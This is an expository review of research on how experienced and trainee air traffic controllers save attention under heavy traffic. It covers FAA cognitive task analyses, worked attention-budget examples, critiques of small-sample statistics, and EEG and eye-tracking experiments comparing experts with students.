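# How expert and novice air traffic controllers differ in saving effort under heavy traffic

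## What a controller does, and what it means to economize

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft from colliding and keep traffic moving between airports. Tower controllers manage the runways and the air close to them, approach controllers guide aircraft in and out of busy airports, and en route controllers use radar and radio to handle the aircraft in between. A controller's traffic rises and falls over a shift, sometimes steeply, but the attention available stays about the same, so each aircraft gets less of it when traffic builds. Psychologists have studied how controllers cope with this since the 1960s, including whether experienced controllers cope differently from trainees. People who supervise several drones or AI agents at once now face a similar problem, so the research is also useful outside aviation.

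### The job

Controllers divide the airspace into blocks called sectors. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the system. *Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the FAA's standing orders to controllers, defines a sector as the airspace for which one team is jointly responsible. One, two or three people may work a sector, and the tasks are the same regardless of the number. The radar controller talks to the pilots, watches the radar display and gives most of the instructions. The radar associate, an assistant at the next position, works the telephone lines to other sectors, keeps flight records up to date and uses planning software to look for upcoming problems. The order does not divide the two jobs absolutely, and it lists ensuring separation between aircraft as the first duty of both.

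Separation is the minimum distance, horizontal or vertical, that controllers must keep between aircraft. *Expertise in Aviation* (Wickens and Dehais, 2019) describes it as a hockey-puck-shaped zone around each aircraft, whose size varies by region. Controllers must act before one aircraft reaches another's zone, so much of their work is prediction. A predicted loss of separation is called a conflict. Controllers also have to keep traffic flowing, which in busy airspace means packing aircraft closely, and that makes separation harder to maintain. Pilots learn a fairly clear order of priorities (fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then talk), but controllers have no equally clear rule for how much spacing to trade for flow.

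A flight crosses many sectors, and at each boundary one controller transfers responsibility for it to the next in a handoff. *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce* (Hall, Grigg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the FAA based on about 60 hours of observation at three en route centers, found that the receiving controller decides whether to accept or refuse an aircraft by weighing the present workload, the weather, any traffic restrictions in force and whether the flight plan is valid.

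Each aircraft has its own flight data, such as its call sign, type, route, speed and altitude. Controllers long kept these data on paper strips, one for each aircraft, and wrote every instruction on the strip as they gave it. Many now use an electronic version. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) counted 31 possible fields on a strip. Fifteen aircraft could therefore have 465 entries, far more than anyone could keep in mind while talking to pilots. Controllers call what they do keep in mind "the picture". Researchers call it situation awareness, the knowledge of what is present, what it means and what will happen next.

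It takes years to learn to do this alone. In the United States, recruits without experience take an aptitude test, pass medical and security checks and spend three to five months at the FAA's academy. Those who pass go to a facility and train on live traffic beside an instructor, who remains responsible for the positions the trainee is working (FAA notice *N JO 7210.965*). They qualify on one position at a time and become certified controllers once they can work every position in their area. Certification at en route centers took an average of 4.3 years in fiscal 2019, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), though the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028* still gives two to three years.

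### Taskload and workload

The same fifteen aircraft can be easy for one controller and exhausting for another. Researchers therefore separate taskload, the demands of the traffic, from workload, the effort a particular person needs to meet them. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a broad review of human factors in air traffic control, adds that the results also depend on the strategies a controller uses to cope with the traffic. Even the same controller may use different strategies on different days, such as planning ahead or dropping minor tasks.

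Early research tended to leave out how controllers respond to traffic. In one study described by the National Research Council, observers at 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York rated how busy the controllers looked. The ratings rose with peak traffic counts but were unrelated to more elaborate formulas for traffic difficulty. One problem is that a controller who sits still may be thinking hard. The review's larger criticism is that such studies treated the controller like a metal bar, in which a given load produces a given stress, with no response to the load. Later work includes that response. In *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Loft, Sanderson and colleagues (2007) proposed predicting workload from a model of how controllers manage it. Experimenters now routinely set the traffic load and measure the workload. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller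 Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, for example, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues gave 18 controllers light, moderate and heavy traffic in a simulator and tried to predict their workload from eye-tracking data.

The idea that controllers respond actively to load owes most to the French psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio. According to the National Research Council, his 1971 study was the first to show that controllers met an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. Sperandio's *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (1978) explains that, for a given controller and task, some working methods take less effort than others. As demand rises, the controller uses these methods more and relaxes self-imposed standards of quality. For instance, a controller who likes to give every flight the most direct route might put them all on a standard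 one. The changes affect how controllers reason, what information they take in and pass on, and how they share tasks with the colleague beside them. The method determines the workload, which in turn prompts the next change of method. In Sperandio's account, this loop delays overload and makes its onset more gradual.

Economizing means using less attention or action per aircraft so as to handle more aircraft safely. It is easy to confuse with other ways of coping with heavy traffic. Controllers can hold aircraft outside the sector, space them further apart or ask a colleague to take over a task. Those measures protect the controller but delay aircraft or give other people more work. Supervisors can also split a busy sector in two. Hall and colleagues watched a supervisor who saw a surge coming, worked out that a controller would be back from a break in time to open the second half, and called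 over the intercom to make sure. After a split, however, the two controllers must coordinate, and each has less time to fit an aircraft into their mental picture of the traffic.

### An attention budget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller has fifteen aircraft and each needs 6 seconds of attention every minute. That adds up to 90 seconds, which is more than a minute allows. Now suppose the controller economizes by judging that eight of them are "not a factor", the controllers' phrase for an aircraft that will not affect any other and needs little further attention. Each of these needs only a 1-second glance every minute. The eight then take 8 seconds and the other seven take 42, for a total of 50, which leaves 10 seconds to spare.

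| How the controller treats the fifteen aircraft (invented figures) | Seconds needed per minute |
|---|---|
| All fifteen at 6 seconds | 90 |
| All fifteen at 4 seconds | 60 |
| Seven at 6 seconds, eight at 1 second | 50 |
| Seven at 4 seconds, eight at 1 second | 36 |

A controller can gain capacity here in two ways. The first is to spend less time on each aircraft. A controller who needs only 4 seconds per aircraft can just manage all fifteen without sorting them. The second is to sort correctly, which saves 5 seconds for every aircraft moved to the short glance. In this example, moving six aircraft would be just enough to fit all fifteen into the minute. An expert might be better at either or both, and a study that records only how many aircraft people can handle cannot show which.

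There is good reason to expect experienced controllers to handle aircraft with less effort. The National Research Council notes that an expert can often meet a fairly complex event with a memorized rule where a novice has to reason it out. But Wickens and Dehais point out that practice makes a task automatic only when the same situation always calls for the same action. Many decisions in aviation depend too much on circumstances for that, so some aircraft will still take 6 seconds to handle, however experienced the controller.

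Sorting the aircraft carries the greater danger. Treating a harmless aircraft as one that matters wastes 5 seconds, and with 10 to spare, the controller can make two such mistakes. Treating one of the seven aircraft that matter as harmless is worse and harder to notice. The total falls from 50 seconds to 45, so the controller has more time to spare than before, but an aircraft on its way to a conflict gets only one glance a minute. That glance may miss the problem, since the National Research Council stresses that controllers, like experts in every field, see what they expect far more readily than what they don't. A correct judgment can also go out of date when a pilot misunderstands an instruction or asks to fly around a storm.

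Sorting takes attention too. If judging each aircraft took 2 seconds, judging all fifteen in the same minute would add 30 seconds to the 50 already needed, and the total would again exceed the minute available. A controller who judges each aircraft at the handoff spreads that work over many minutes. A controller who seems fast under heavy traffic may therefore have done some of the work earlier, when there was time.

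The sum above is a simple form of what engineers call time-line analysis, which divides the time that tasks need by the time available and counts anything over 100 percent as overload. By that measure, the controller starts at 150 percent and sorting brings the figure down to 83. The National Research Council objects that some tasks overlap. A controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar, but not while listening to another controller. The seconds are therefore best read as a rough measure of the attention each aircraft takes.

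### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have chosen their experts by years of service, certification, work as an instructor, or knowledge of the particular sector. "Novice" is defined just as loosely, and may mean a trainee who has handled real traffic or a student who has never controlled an aircraft. Wickens and Dehais distinguish experience, which is easy to count, from proficiency, which is how well a person does the job. Long experience does not guarantee proficiency. They cite research on pilots in which hours spent flying in bad weather predicted good decisions about bad weather better than total flying hours did. A controller may likewise learn little about saving effort in a crowded sector from ten years in a quiet one.

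Certification seems a firmer marker of expertise, since it means a facility has judged the person fit to work alone. But the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* of 2025 notes that trainees who have qualified on a position work it independently, so a study's "novices" may already be competent at the task it sets them. Certified controllers are also a selected group, because many recruits fail at the academy or later. When a study compares them with new trainees, part of the difference may have existed before training. Instructors have passed a further round of selection, which makes them even less typical.

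Much of a controller's skill belongs to one sector, with its routes, terrain, local procedures and usual mix of traffic, and an event that a controller handles by rule at home may need working out from scratch elsewhere, according to the National Research Council. The FAA puts certified controllers who move to another facility back into training, and it counted about 1,000 of them in April 2026. Experiments that use the experts' home sector therefore measure local knowledge along with general skill. Using an invented sector gives everyone the same start but removes part of what made the experts expert, so a small difference between the groups may be a poor guide to how they differ at work.

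### Four claims

Four claims about experienced controllers recur, and each relates to part of the attention budget. The first is that experts attend selectively, picking out the aircraft that matter and giving little attention to the rest. This is the sorting in the example. To support this claim, a study has to show that experts choose better, because overwhelmed beginners also look at less.

The second claim is that experts also remember selectively, keeping what they need about the important aircraft and forgetting other flight data. If so, a certified controller might do no better than a trainee, or even worse, on a test of everything on the screen, despite having just as good a mental picture of the traffic. The result would depend on what the test covered.

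The third claim, that experts plan further ahead, would explain how they find time to sort. Planning further ahead can mean looking more minutes into the future, including more aircraft in a single plan, or preparing a fallback. A controller could do one of these without the others.

The last claim is that experts saturate later. Saturation is the point at which changing methods no longer helps and the controller begins to miss or delay tasks. This claim matters most for safety and is the easiest to get wrong, because a controller can also appear to saturate later by holding aircraft outside the sector or passing work to a colleague. A fair test has to give experts and novices the same traffic and record any work they delay or hand to others.

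## Think-aloud comparisons of experts, intermediates and novices

A controller who has decided to leave an aircraft alone looks the same as one who has not noticed it. To learn whether experts sort their traffic differently, researchers therefore have to find out what controllers are thinking as well as what they do. Around 1990, the contractor Human Technology Inc. did a large study of this kind for the FAA, which was preparing a new training course for en route controllers and needed to know how experts' knowledge and methods differed from those of people still learning. The study was a cognitive task analysis, which uses methods such as interviews and replayed simulations to find out what knowledge and decisions a job requires.

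### Participants and methods

*Cognitive Task Analysis of Prioritization in Air Traffic Control* (1992) describes the first phase, which drew participants from all 20 en route centers in the continental United States. They fell into four skill levels, from FAA trainees who had not yet had formal radar training to expert controllers who worked as supervisors.

The researchers used seven procedures: an open-ended interview, an interview with set questions, an interview about critical incidents, a test of cognitive style, a paired problem-solving exercise, and two procedures on a radar simulator called the Dynamic Simulator, or DYSIM. They used one simulator procedure to model how controllers performed and the other to give them structured problems to solve. From the results they drew up a list of 12 primary tasks, a hierarchy of experts' goals, a description of how experts organize their knowledge,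 and three categories of strategy. *Cognitive Task Analysis of Expertise in Air Traffic Control* (Seamster, Redding and colleagues, 1993) later presented the work in a psychology journal. It lists 13 tasks instead of 12; analysts have some freedom in deciding where one task ends and the next begins.

Interviews are the weakest of these methods for finding out what controllers do. In *En Route Air Traffic Controllers' Use of Flight Progress Strips*, Vortac notes that answers in the structured interview reinforced the view that the paper strips were unimportant. Yet controllers who worked with strips wrote every instruction on them. People can give little thought to a tool they use all day, and their opinion of it is a poor measure of how much they depend on it.

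The structured simulator problems were closer to real work. Participants handled two, both set at 65 percent complexity, a moderate load well below the heaviest traffic. The sector was fictional, so nobody knew it from experience. Afterwards, the researchers replayed each problem while the participant explained what he or she had been doing and why, because controllers can hardly think aloud while talking to pilots.

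The researchers then identified the strategies in the explanations and coded each one as planning, monitoring or workload management. Controllers use planning strategies to deal with traffic in advance, monitoring strategies to track how it develops, and workload-management strategies to keep their own workload manageable. The researchers counted both the total number of times strategies were used, including repeats, and the number of different strategies.

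### Fewer strategies, but more kinds

*Cognitive Task Analysis of En Route Air Traffic Control* (1992), the report on the second phase, compares experts, intermediates and novices. Experts used the fewest strategies in total but the greatest variety.

| Count | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total strategies, as printed | 114 | 136 | 162 |
| Total strategies, adding up the report's tables | about 210 | about 252 | about 272 |
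| Different strategies on problem 1 | 27 | 23 | 22 |
| Uses of "identify aircraft that are not a factor" | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Experts mentioned fewer strategies in total than novices but a greater variety, which is unusual because someone who mentions more strategies has more chances to mention a new one. If each group's reported total was split evenly between the two problems, experts used each of their different strategies about twice on the first problem, and novices used each of theirs nearly four times. The report also found that experts' strategies varied with context, which is consistent with novices returning to a few familiar methods while experts pick one to suit the situation.

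Experts used more workload-management strategies than intermediates and novices did. They reported fewer strategies overall, so they must have reported fewer planning and monitoring strategies combined. This resembles the regulation of workload that Sperandio described, although he was writing about rising traffic and these experts were handling a moderate level.

The most direct evidence about sorting is how often each group used the strategy of identifying aircraft that are not a factor. Experts used it 12 times, intermediates 5 times and novices twice. Based on the printed totals, it made up roughly one in 10 of the experts' strategies, one in 27 of the intermediates' and one in 81 of the novices'.

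However, the totals in the table don't match the sums of the report's own tables. The sums are about 1.8 times the printed totals for experts and intermediates but 1.7 times for novices, so no single multiplier converts one set into the other. In both sets, experts have the lowest totals and novices the highest.

The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Experts used 30 percent fewer strategies than novices on the printed figures, but 23 percent fewer on the summed figures. They used about a sixth fewer than intermediates on both. Intermediates used 16 percent fewer than novices on the printed figures, but only 7 percent fewer on the summed figures. The evidence that experts used fewer strategies is therefore stronger than any evidence that the number falls steadily with each stage of training.

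### How far to trust the counts

The groups were small. The report's statistical tests use an error term with 24 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information for estimating how much people vary within a group. Three groups of five working two problems would give 24 if a different person had produced each of the 30 performances. But the same people worked both problems, so fifteen people in three groups leave only 12 degrees of freedom for comparing the groups.

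This matters because a talkative participant will probably be talkative on both problems. Treating the two performances as independent then makes the difference between groups look more certain than it is. In the extreme case, where each participant scored the same on both problems, the second problem would add no information about the groups but would double the test statistic. A result of 3.4, just enough to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level, should then have been 1.7, far below the 3.9 needed with 12 degrees of freedom. Real scores are less consistent than that, so the exaggeration is probably smaller, but a result that only just passed the test may not be significant in a correct one.

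Each group had about five people, so one person could also shift a count noticeably. A single trainee may have accounted for both of the novices' uses of "not a factor", and one expert could have accounted for six of the experts' 12.

The variety figure needs care for a similar reason. Even on the higher totals, five experts would have averaged about 21 strategies per problem, including repeats, so the 27 different strategies must be a count for the whole group. Five flexible experts could produce that count, but so could five who each kept to a few different favorites. The report's finding that strategies changed with context favors flexibility, though some experts may also have relied on favorites.

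The larger problem is that the study counted what people said about their work, and people often cannot report steps that practice has made automatic. An expert might therefore mention fewer strategies than a novice while using just as many. This is a serious objection to treating the lower total as evidence of economizing, because experts could produce that total without saving any attention beyond what practice already saves.

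The objection is much weaker against the "not a factor" result than against the lower total. If experts simply reported less of everything, they should have mentioned this strategy less often too, but they mentioned it six times as often as novices. The same reasoning supports the higher count of workload-management strategies. However, one of these two results rests on only 19 uses across all three groups.

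Those 19 uses may have other explanations. "Not a factor" is controllers' jargon, and experts may use it more readily when explaining their decisions because they have said it for years. A trainee might have set the same aircraft aside without using the phrase. The replay also came after the problem was over, when everyone knew which aircraft had caused trouble, so an expert could remember dismissing an aircraft earlier than they actually had.

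The number of dismissals also does not show whether they were correct, since a wrong dismissal saves time too. To show that experts sort better, a study would have to compare each dismissal with what the aircraft later did and count the aircraft that participants ignored without comment.

In one respect, however, the differences are more impressive because the sector was fictional. Experts could not rely on local knowledge, such as knowing that a certain morning flight always turns north before it reaches the busy part of the sector. If they still dismissed more aircraft than novices did, they were probably using general knowledge of how traffic behaves. In their own sectors, they might have dismissed even more, with less thought.

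Both problems had the same complexity, so the comparison cannot show how any group changed its methods as traffic grew. The second phase included an overload problem, but only five experts and no novices worked on it.

### Grouping aircraft into events

The FAA analysis suggests that experts sometimes think about several aircraft together, whereas the attention budget in the previous section counted the controller's time for each aircraft separately. The analysis represents an expert's mental model as eight panels, each holding one part of the controller's knowledge of the situation, and groups aircraft into traffic events. An event might involve one aircraft or several whose movements have to be considered together.

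The panels come from COGNET ("cognitive network of tasks"), a modeling method the researchers used in the first phase. COGNET represents a person's working knowledge as a blackboard divided into panels. New information changes the board, and particular patterns on it prompt the person to take up particular tasks. The second-phase report therefore treats the mental model as both a way of organizing knowledge and a strategy for using it on the job.

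An invented example shows how grouping saves effort. Five aircraft are flying west along the same route to the same airport, ten miles apart at 24,000 feet. A sixth is approaching the route from the side at the same altitude. A controller who checks the sixth against each of the five in turn finds that it will pass too close to the third. Turning it to pass behind the third brings it too close to the fourth, so the controller has to start checking again. The minimum separation is five miles, so a ten-mile gap is too small to cross safely at the same altitude.

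A controller who sees the traffic as one event, a line of five arrivals with another aircraft about to cross it, can solve the problem with one decision and one radio call. Telling the crossing aircraft to climb to 26,000 feet before it reaches the route puts it safely above all five arrivals, so the controller no longer needs to work out which of them it would have met.

Grouping does not always save radio calls. If other traffic prevented the sixth aircraft from climbing or descending, the controller might have to move the five arrivals down instead. That could still be a single decision, but it would take five instructions, each of which a pilot has to read back. Under heavy traffic, radio time can become the limit, and grouping the aircraft well then gives an expert less advantage over a novice.

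The mental effort saved by grouping aircraft grows quickly with traffic. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, any of which could conflict, but if they are placed in four groups, there are only six pairs of groups. The controller still has to check spacing within each group, but for aircraft in a line on one route, that mostly means comparing each with the one ahead. Grouping is therefore a third way to gain capacity, besides speed and sorting.

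It also creates a third way to go wrong. Suppose the last of the five arrivals has descended slowly and is still at 26,000 feet when the controller climbs the crossing aircraft. The plan suits the other four arrivals but not this one. A controller who thinks of "the arrivals at 24,000" may be slow to notice the exception, and a novice who checks every aircraft separately might find it first.

The evidence for this account of grouping is weaker than the evidence for the strategy counts. The researchers used in-depth interviews with experts to elaborate and validate the mental model. Interviews are a reasonable way to describe how experts organize traffic, but agreement among experts cannot show that novices organize it differently. Trainees may also see a line of arrivals as one event, since the pattern is obvious on the radar display. Experts may differ mainly in recognizing less obvious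 groups, or in knowing when an aircraft no longer belongs to one.

### A newer and more detailed analysis

In 1997 the National Research Council listed the FAA study among the task analyses behind its own account of the controller's job, although it relied most heavily on earlier work by Ammerman and colleagues. In 2025 Hall and colleagues, working for the MITRE Corporation, again examined the mental work the job requires, in much finer detail.

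The newer study divided the work of en route centers into 633 tasks. Of these, 368 belong to radar controllers and radar associates, 134 to controllers of oceanic airspace, 77 to supervisors and 54 to the staff who manage traffic flows through the center. The 12 primary tasks of the earlier analysis cover broadly the same job as the 368, so the newer study has about 30 tasks for each of the older ones, mainly because it divided the work more finely.

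The MITRE team first drafted task descriptions with its own air traffic specialists. It then corrected them through observation and discussion at the Seattle, Oakland and Miami centers, which it chose to cover a wide range of conditions, including mountains, ocean, airspace without radar, and space launches. Flow diagrams show the steps of each task. Cognitive models add the goals, cues and strategies behind those steps, using a method called GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), which usually describes how a practiced person carries out a familiar task.

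This design separates the work by position, not by level of experience, and leaves out the on-the-job instruction of trainees. Hall and colleagues reasonably concentrated on frequent tasks that directly affect operations, because the FAA plans to use the results in computer simulations of controllers' performance. But their 633 tasks cannot be used to confirm or contradict the differences found three decades earlier. Simulating a trainee would require separate data on how long the trainee takes to do each task and which method the trainee would choose, and those data would have to come from another comparison of experts and novices.

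## Simulations of heavy traffic and overload

Controllers can mostly work the way they like in moderate traffic, but they have to give something up when traffic is very heavy. Experts and trainees may differ in what they give up and how early. The second phase of the FAA's cognitive task analysis included a simulator problem with traffic heavy enough to force experts to make this choice.

### The 1992 overload problem

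The overload problem ran for 20 minutes at about 125 percent workload. The researchers had set the earlier problems at 65 percent complexity, so the overload problem was nearly twice as demanding if both figures use the same scale. One participant stopped after 12 minutes. The researchers obtained seven complete transcripts and coded the best five, which came from the five experts in the analysis.

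If the figure means that the traffic required 125 percent of the time available, a controller would face 25 minutes of work in 20 minutes and leave five minutes undone. If the traffic afterwards required only 80 percent of the time available, the controller would have 12 spare seconds every minute and need another 25 minutes to catch up. Saving a fifth of the time on every task, or dropping a fifth of the work, would prevent the backlog.

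The experts dropped or postponed handoffs, requests, services to pilots and the marking of flight strips. Workload management made up about 22 percent of their strategies, and the rest involved planning and monitoring the traffic, although they gave up much of their long-term planning.

The consequences depend on which task controllers put aside. If a controller doesn't offer a pilot a more direct route, the flight only takes a little longer. If a controller leaves a strip unmarked, they have to remember the instruction until there is time to write it down. Postponing a handoff can leave a colleague in the next sector waiting.

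Postponing tasks also makes it hard for an observer to tell when a controller is saturated. The strips look the same whether a controller has decided to leave them for five minutes and is still managing the workload, or has forgotten them and begun to lose control of it. The researchers recorded the signs by which experts recognized overload. The timing of these signs matters as much as the signs themselves, because some, such as a pilot having to call twice, appear only after the controller has already missed something.

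The researchers also examined which strategies were associated with fewer errors. Correlations range from −1 to +1, and a negative one here means that people who used a strategy more tended to make fewer errors. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with results from five people.

| Measure | Correlation with errors | Approximate 95 percent interval |
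|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | −.91 | −.99 to −.14 |
| Identifying aircraft that are not a factor | −.80 | −.99 to +.28 |
| Expediting, or getting traffic to move sooner | −.80 | −.99 to +.28 |
| Years of certified experience | +.74 | −.41 to +.98 |

The first two results fit the idea that experts handle heavy traffic by sorting it and monitoring what matters. But with five people, a correlation has to reach about .88 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only the correlation for monitoring does. The researchers also tested many relationships. If there were no real effects, 20 independent tests would still have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

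Even if the correlation for monitoring is real, errors may reduce monitoring rather than result from a lack of it, because a controller who has made an error has to spend time correcting it. Separating cause from effect would require knowing the order of events in each run, for example whether monitoring dropped before or after the first error.

The strangest result is that the controllers who had been certified longest tended to make more errors. This could easily be chance. It could also reflect age, or years spent supervising instead of working busy traffic. Skill might also grow quickly during training and level off after certification, but a comparison of five certified controllers can't show how skill changes during training.

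Another difficulty is that the correlations use only the best five transcripts, which leaves out the person who stopped at 12 minutes, the clearest case of saturation in the exercise. The overload problem therefore only suggests the hypothesis that controllers who keep monitoring and dismissing aircraft under overload make fewer errors. It included no novices, so it cannot show whether trainees give up these strategies sooner.

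### What earlier saturation should look like

If trainees saturate sooner than experts, the gap between them should widen as traffic grows, which statisticians call an interaction between experience and load. A constant gap would mean only that trainees find the work harder at every traffic level. Whether the gap widens also depends on what the researcher measures.

Suppose a trainee needs 20 percent more time than an expert for every task, and neither sheds any work. A person's attention is limited, so effort cannot exceed 100 percent, and any work beyond that point piles up.

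| Traffic (invented figures) | Time demanded: expert / trainee | Effort: expert / trainee | Backlog after 20 minutes: expert / trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% / 72% | 60% / 72% | None / none |
| Heavy | 90% / 108% | 90% / 100% | None / 1.6 minutes |
| Overload | 125% / 150% | 100% / 100% | 5 minutes / 10 minutes |

As traffic increases, the gap in backlog grows from nothing to five minutes, while the gap in effort shrinks from 12 points to none, even though the trainee saturates first. Researchers who measured only brain activity or rated effort might therefore find the two groups most alike in the heaviest traffic and wrongly conclude that experience had stopped mattering. In moderate traffic, errors and delays don't show the trainee's smaller spare capacity because both people finish everything.

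In the example, a constant disadvantage in speed is enough to make the trainee break down earlier, even though the trainee is no worse at coping with overload itself. To show that experts have special methods for heavy traffic, a study would have to find a wider gap between experts and trainees than the experts' ordinary advantage predicts. It would need to measure both effort and performance at a minimum of two traffic levels, one moderate and one above the trainees' limit.

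### Experiments that vary both experience and traffic

Few experiments have compared people with different levels of experience under different amounts of traffic. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) call research on how workload differs between experienced and inexperienced controllers at different levels of difficulty "quite insufficient". Most of the relevant experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Slow waves called theta, measured over the front of the head, tend to strengthen as a task demands more mental effort.

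The study closest to the design needed is *Tracking Workload and Engagement in Air Traffic Control Students* (Bernhardt, Jorgenson and colleagues, 2017), from the University of North Dakota. The researchers tested 47 students, 27 with more experience and 20 with less, on a simulated approach-control scenario with five phases. The phases differed in how many aircraft were released and whether there were also uncontrolled arrivals and departures. All the students knew the simulator but not the scenario, which was set in a fictitious airspace that the FAA uses for training.

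Bernhardt and colleagues measured effort as well as errors because two students can perform equally well while one works much harder and so has less capacity left for an emergency. They predicted that the less experienced group would show higher workload, higher engagement and worse performance.

The EEG estimate of workload was higher in the phase with the most aircraft and uncontrolled traffic than in quieter phases, so the measure was sensitive to traffic. Experience made much less difference. Less experienced students had slightly higher workload and engagement, but Bernhardt and colleagues describe these differences only as trends. They are small differences in overall level, which is a weaker result than a gap that grows with traffic. Both groups made the most errors after the period of highest workload.

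A backlog would explain the timing of the errors, since a controller who falls behind at the peak still has those tasks to do when new traffic eases. Students might also have relaxed too soon. The less experienced students did not have their worst period in an earlier phase than the others, as they might have if they had reached saturation much earlier. A difference of a few minutes could still go undetected within a phase.

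The difference in experience was also small. The researchers divided the students, whose average age was 21, by the most advanced control course they had completed, and all had enough training to do every part of the scenario. This avoids comparing young trainees with much older professionals, but both groups were still in college and neither was close to certification. *The effects of dynamic workload and experience* (2019), a journal article on 47 students with the same split, added pupil diameter to the EEG. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, so the two measures have different weaknesses and are useful for checking each other.

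*EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment* (Borghini, Aricò and colleagues, 2017) compared groups with a wider gap in experience. At the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, 15 experts, aged about 40 on average, and 22 final-year students, aged about 23, worked a 45-minute scenario split equally between easy, medium and hard traffic. The controllers afterwards rated its realism as very high.

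The researchers inserted six events, two for each of three levels of mental control proposed by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based actions are almost automatic, such as using a familiar tool to measure the distance between two aircraft. Rule-based actions apply a known procedure, such as resolving a conflict after a pilot asks for a new altitude. Knowledge-based actions require the person to work out what is happening. In one such event, an aircraft left its planned route while its pilot insisted it was on course. In another, a pilot reported avoiding an aircraft that did not appear on the controller's radar.

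Students had stronger theta activity than experts at the front of the head (p = .005) and further back (p = .0023). Borghini and colleagues interpret this as more information processing and heavier use of working memory, which fits the idea that the same event takes a student more effort. But they also treat a drop in frontal alpha, another brain rhythm, as a sign of attention, and the drop was larger in experts. That would mean the experts were paying more attention, yet the researchers conclude that the experts needed less.

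The experts were also about 17 years older, and brain rhythms change with age. Borghini and colleagues compared each person's activity with a reference period in which that person only watched a radar screen. This removes some of the differences between individuals, but age could still alter how the brain responds to a task.

For the question of saturation, the main limitation is that no events occurred in the hard traffic. Three came in the easy traffic and three in the medium traffic. The researchers feared that adding events to the hard part would make it unrealistic and disrupt the work too much. They compared the groups across events, not at each level of traffic. Their result therefore shows a difference in brain activity below the heaviest load, but not whether it grew, shrank or stayed the same when traffic became hard.

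The most concrete difference in behavior was that most students missed the first knowledge-based event, the aircraft leaving its route. This is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that observers confirmed every controller handled the events correctly. If students did miss the event, they did so in easy or medium traffic with an alarm on the screen, so heavy traffic is not the only reason trainees overlook aircraft. A missed task is therefore poor evidence of saturation unless the same person would have caught it in lighter traffic.

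A more recent comparison at the same school found no significant difference between experts and students in workload measured by EEG (p = .454). In that study, Cartocci and colleagues gave 11 experts and 10 students in the last stage of training AI-generated solutions to conflicts, with or without a colored map of safe and unsafe routes. The map reduced workload by about the same amount in both groups.

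This result is only weak evidence against an expert advantage. The groups were so small that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The participants also judged ready-made solutions to separate conflicts, which gave them little chance to sort traffic, postpone requests or choose an easier method. The researchers did not vary the amount of traffic, so the experiment cannot test whether the gap between experts and novices widens as traffic increases.

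Other studies use only half of the design. In *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors*, Li, Zhu and Shao (2024) recruited 41 licensed controllers aged 26 to 34, who worked half-hour scenarios with up to 6, 21 or 30 aircraft, and one with 21 aircraft and debris on the runway. A computer model identified the workload level from EEG recordings with 100 percent accuracy for 34 controllers and at least 98.6 percent for the other seven.

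The accuracy is impressive, but Li and colleagues always ran the scenarios in the same order, which they chose because it made the EEG recordings easiest to tell apart. The model may therefore have learned partly from fatigue or gradual changes in the recording. The study also had no trainees, so it can't show whether 30 aircraft affected these controllers less than they would affect a beginner.

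By contrast, *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025) tested only novices. The researchers gave 24 participants six 16-minute scenarios that varied both traffic load and sector complexity, and recorded pupil size, blinking and where participants looked. Any gap between these novices and Li's licensed controllers could come from differences in the simulators, tasks and measures.

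There is therefore little direct evidence that trainees saturate sooner. The North Dakota students showed a weak trend in overall effort, and the Toulouse experts and students differed more clearly, but neither group of researchers reported a gap that widened with traffic. These results are compatible with a constant gap, but also with earlier saturation, because the North Dakota students differed little in experience and the Toulouse events stopped before the traffic became hard.

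### Why experts might last longer

It is still reasonable to expect experts to handle more traffic before they saturate, partly because practice makes routine work automatic. Borghini and colleagues describe a limited central capacity that handles whatever needs deliberate control, mostly one thing at a time, while learned sequences handle routine operations. Practice makes these sequences faster and less demanding, and lets them run alongside other work. An expert who can enter an altitude change while thinking about the next conflict has more attention left when the sector fills.

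If this is the main reason, experts should need less effort even in light traffic. Their advantage should be greatest when heavy traffic consists of familiar tasks, and smaller when the same number of aircraft brings problems nobody has practiced. The Toulouse experiment offers some indirect support. A computer model using EEG data could tell skill-based from rule-based events more easily in experts than in students. We would expect this if simple actions had become automatic for experts but students still had to think about them.

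Unfamiliar problems should have an effect out of proportion to their number, because they take up the capacity that automatic routines had freed. An expert who can comfortably handle 20 ordinary flights might struggle with 15 if one pilot reports traffic that isn't on the radar. Automatic work is also prone to slips and lapses, in which someone carries out a practiced action without noticing that it is wrong this time. Experts could therefore make more of these errors than novices, but fewer errors of reasoning.

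Grouping aircraft into events leads to a different prediction, because the effort it saves depends on how the traffic is arranged. Doubling the traffic from 15 aircraft to 30 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, to 435. If all the new aircraft join existing lines, a controller who thinks in groups has more spacing to check but no new groups to compare. Most of the saving disappears if the new aircraft arrive from scattered directions, because there are then many more groups.

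An experimenter could test whether experts rely on grouping by keeping the number of aircraft and conflicts constant while changing how orderly the routes are. If they do, disorderly traffic should hurt them more than it hurts novices who were already checking aircraft separately. Automatic handling of radio calls and data entry should help about equally whether the routes are orderly or not. A thunderstorm that breaks up the normal routes would be a natural version of the same test, although it also brings extra requests from pilots.

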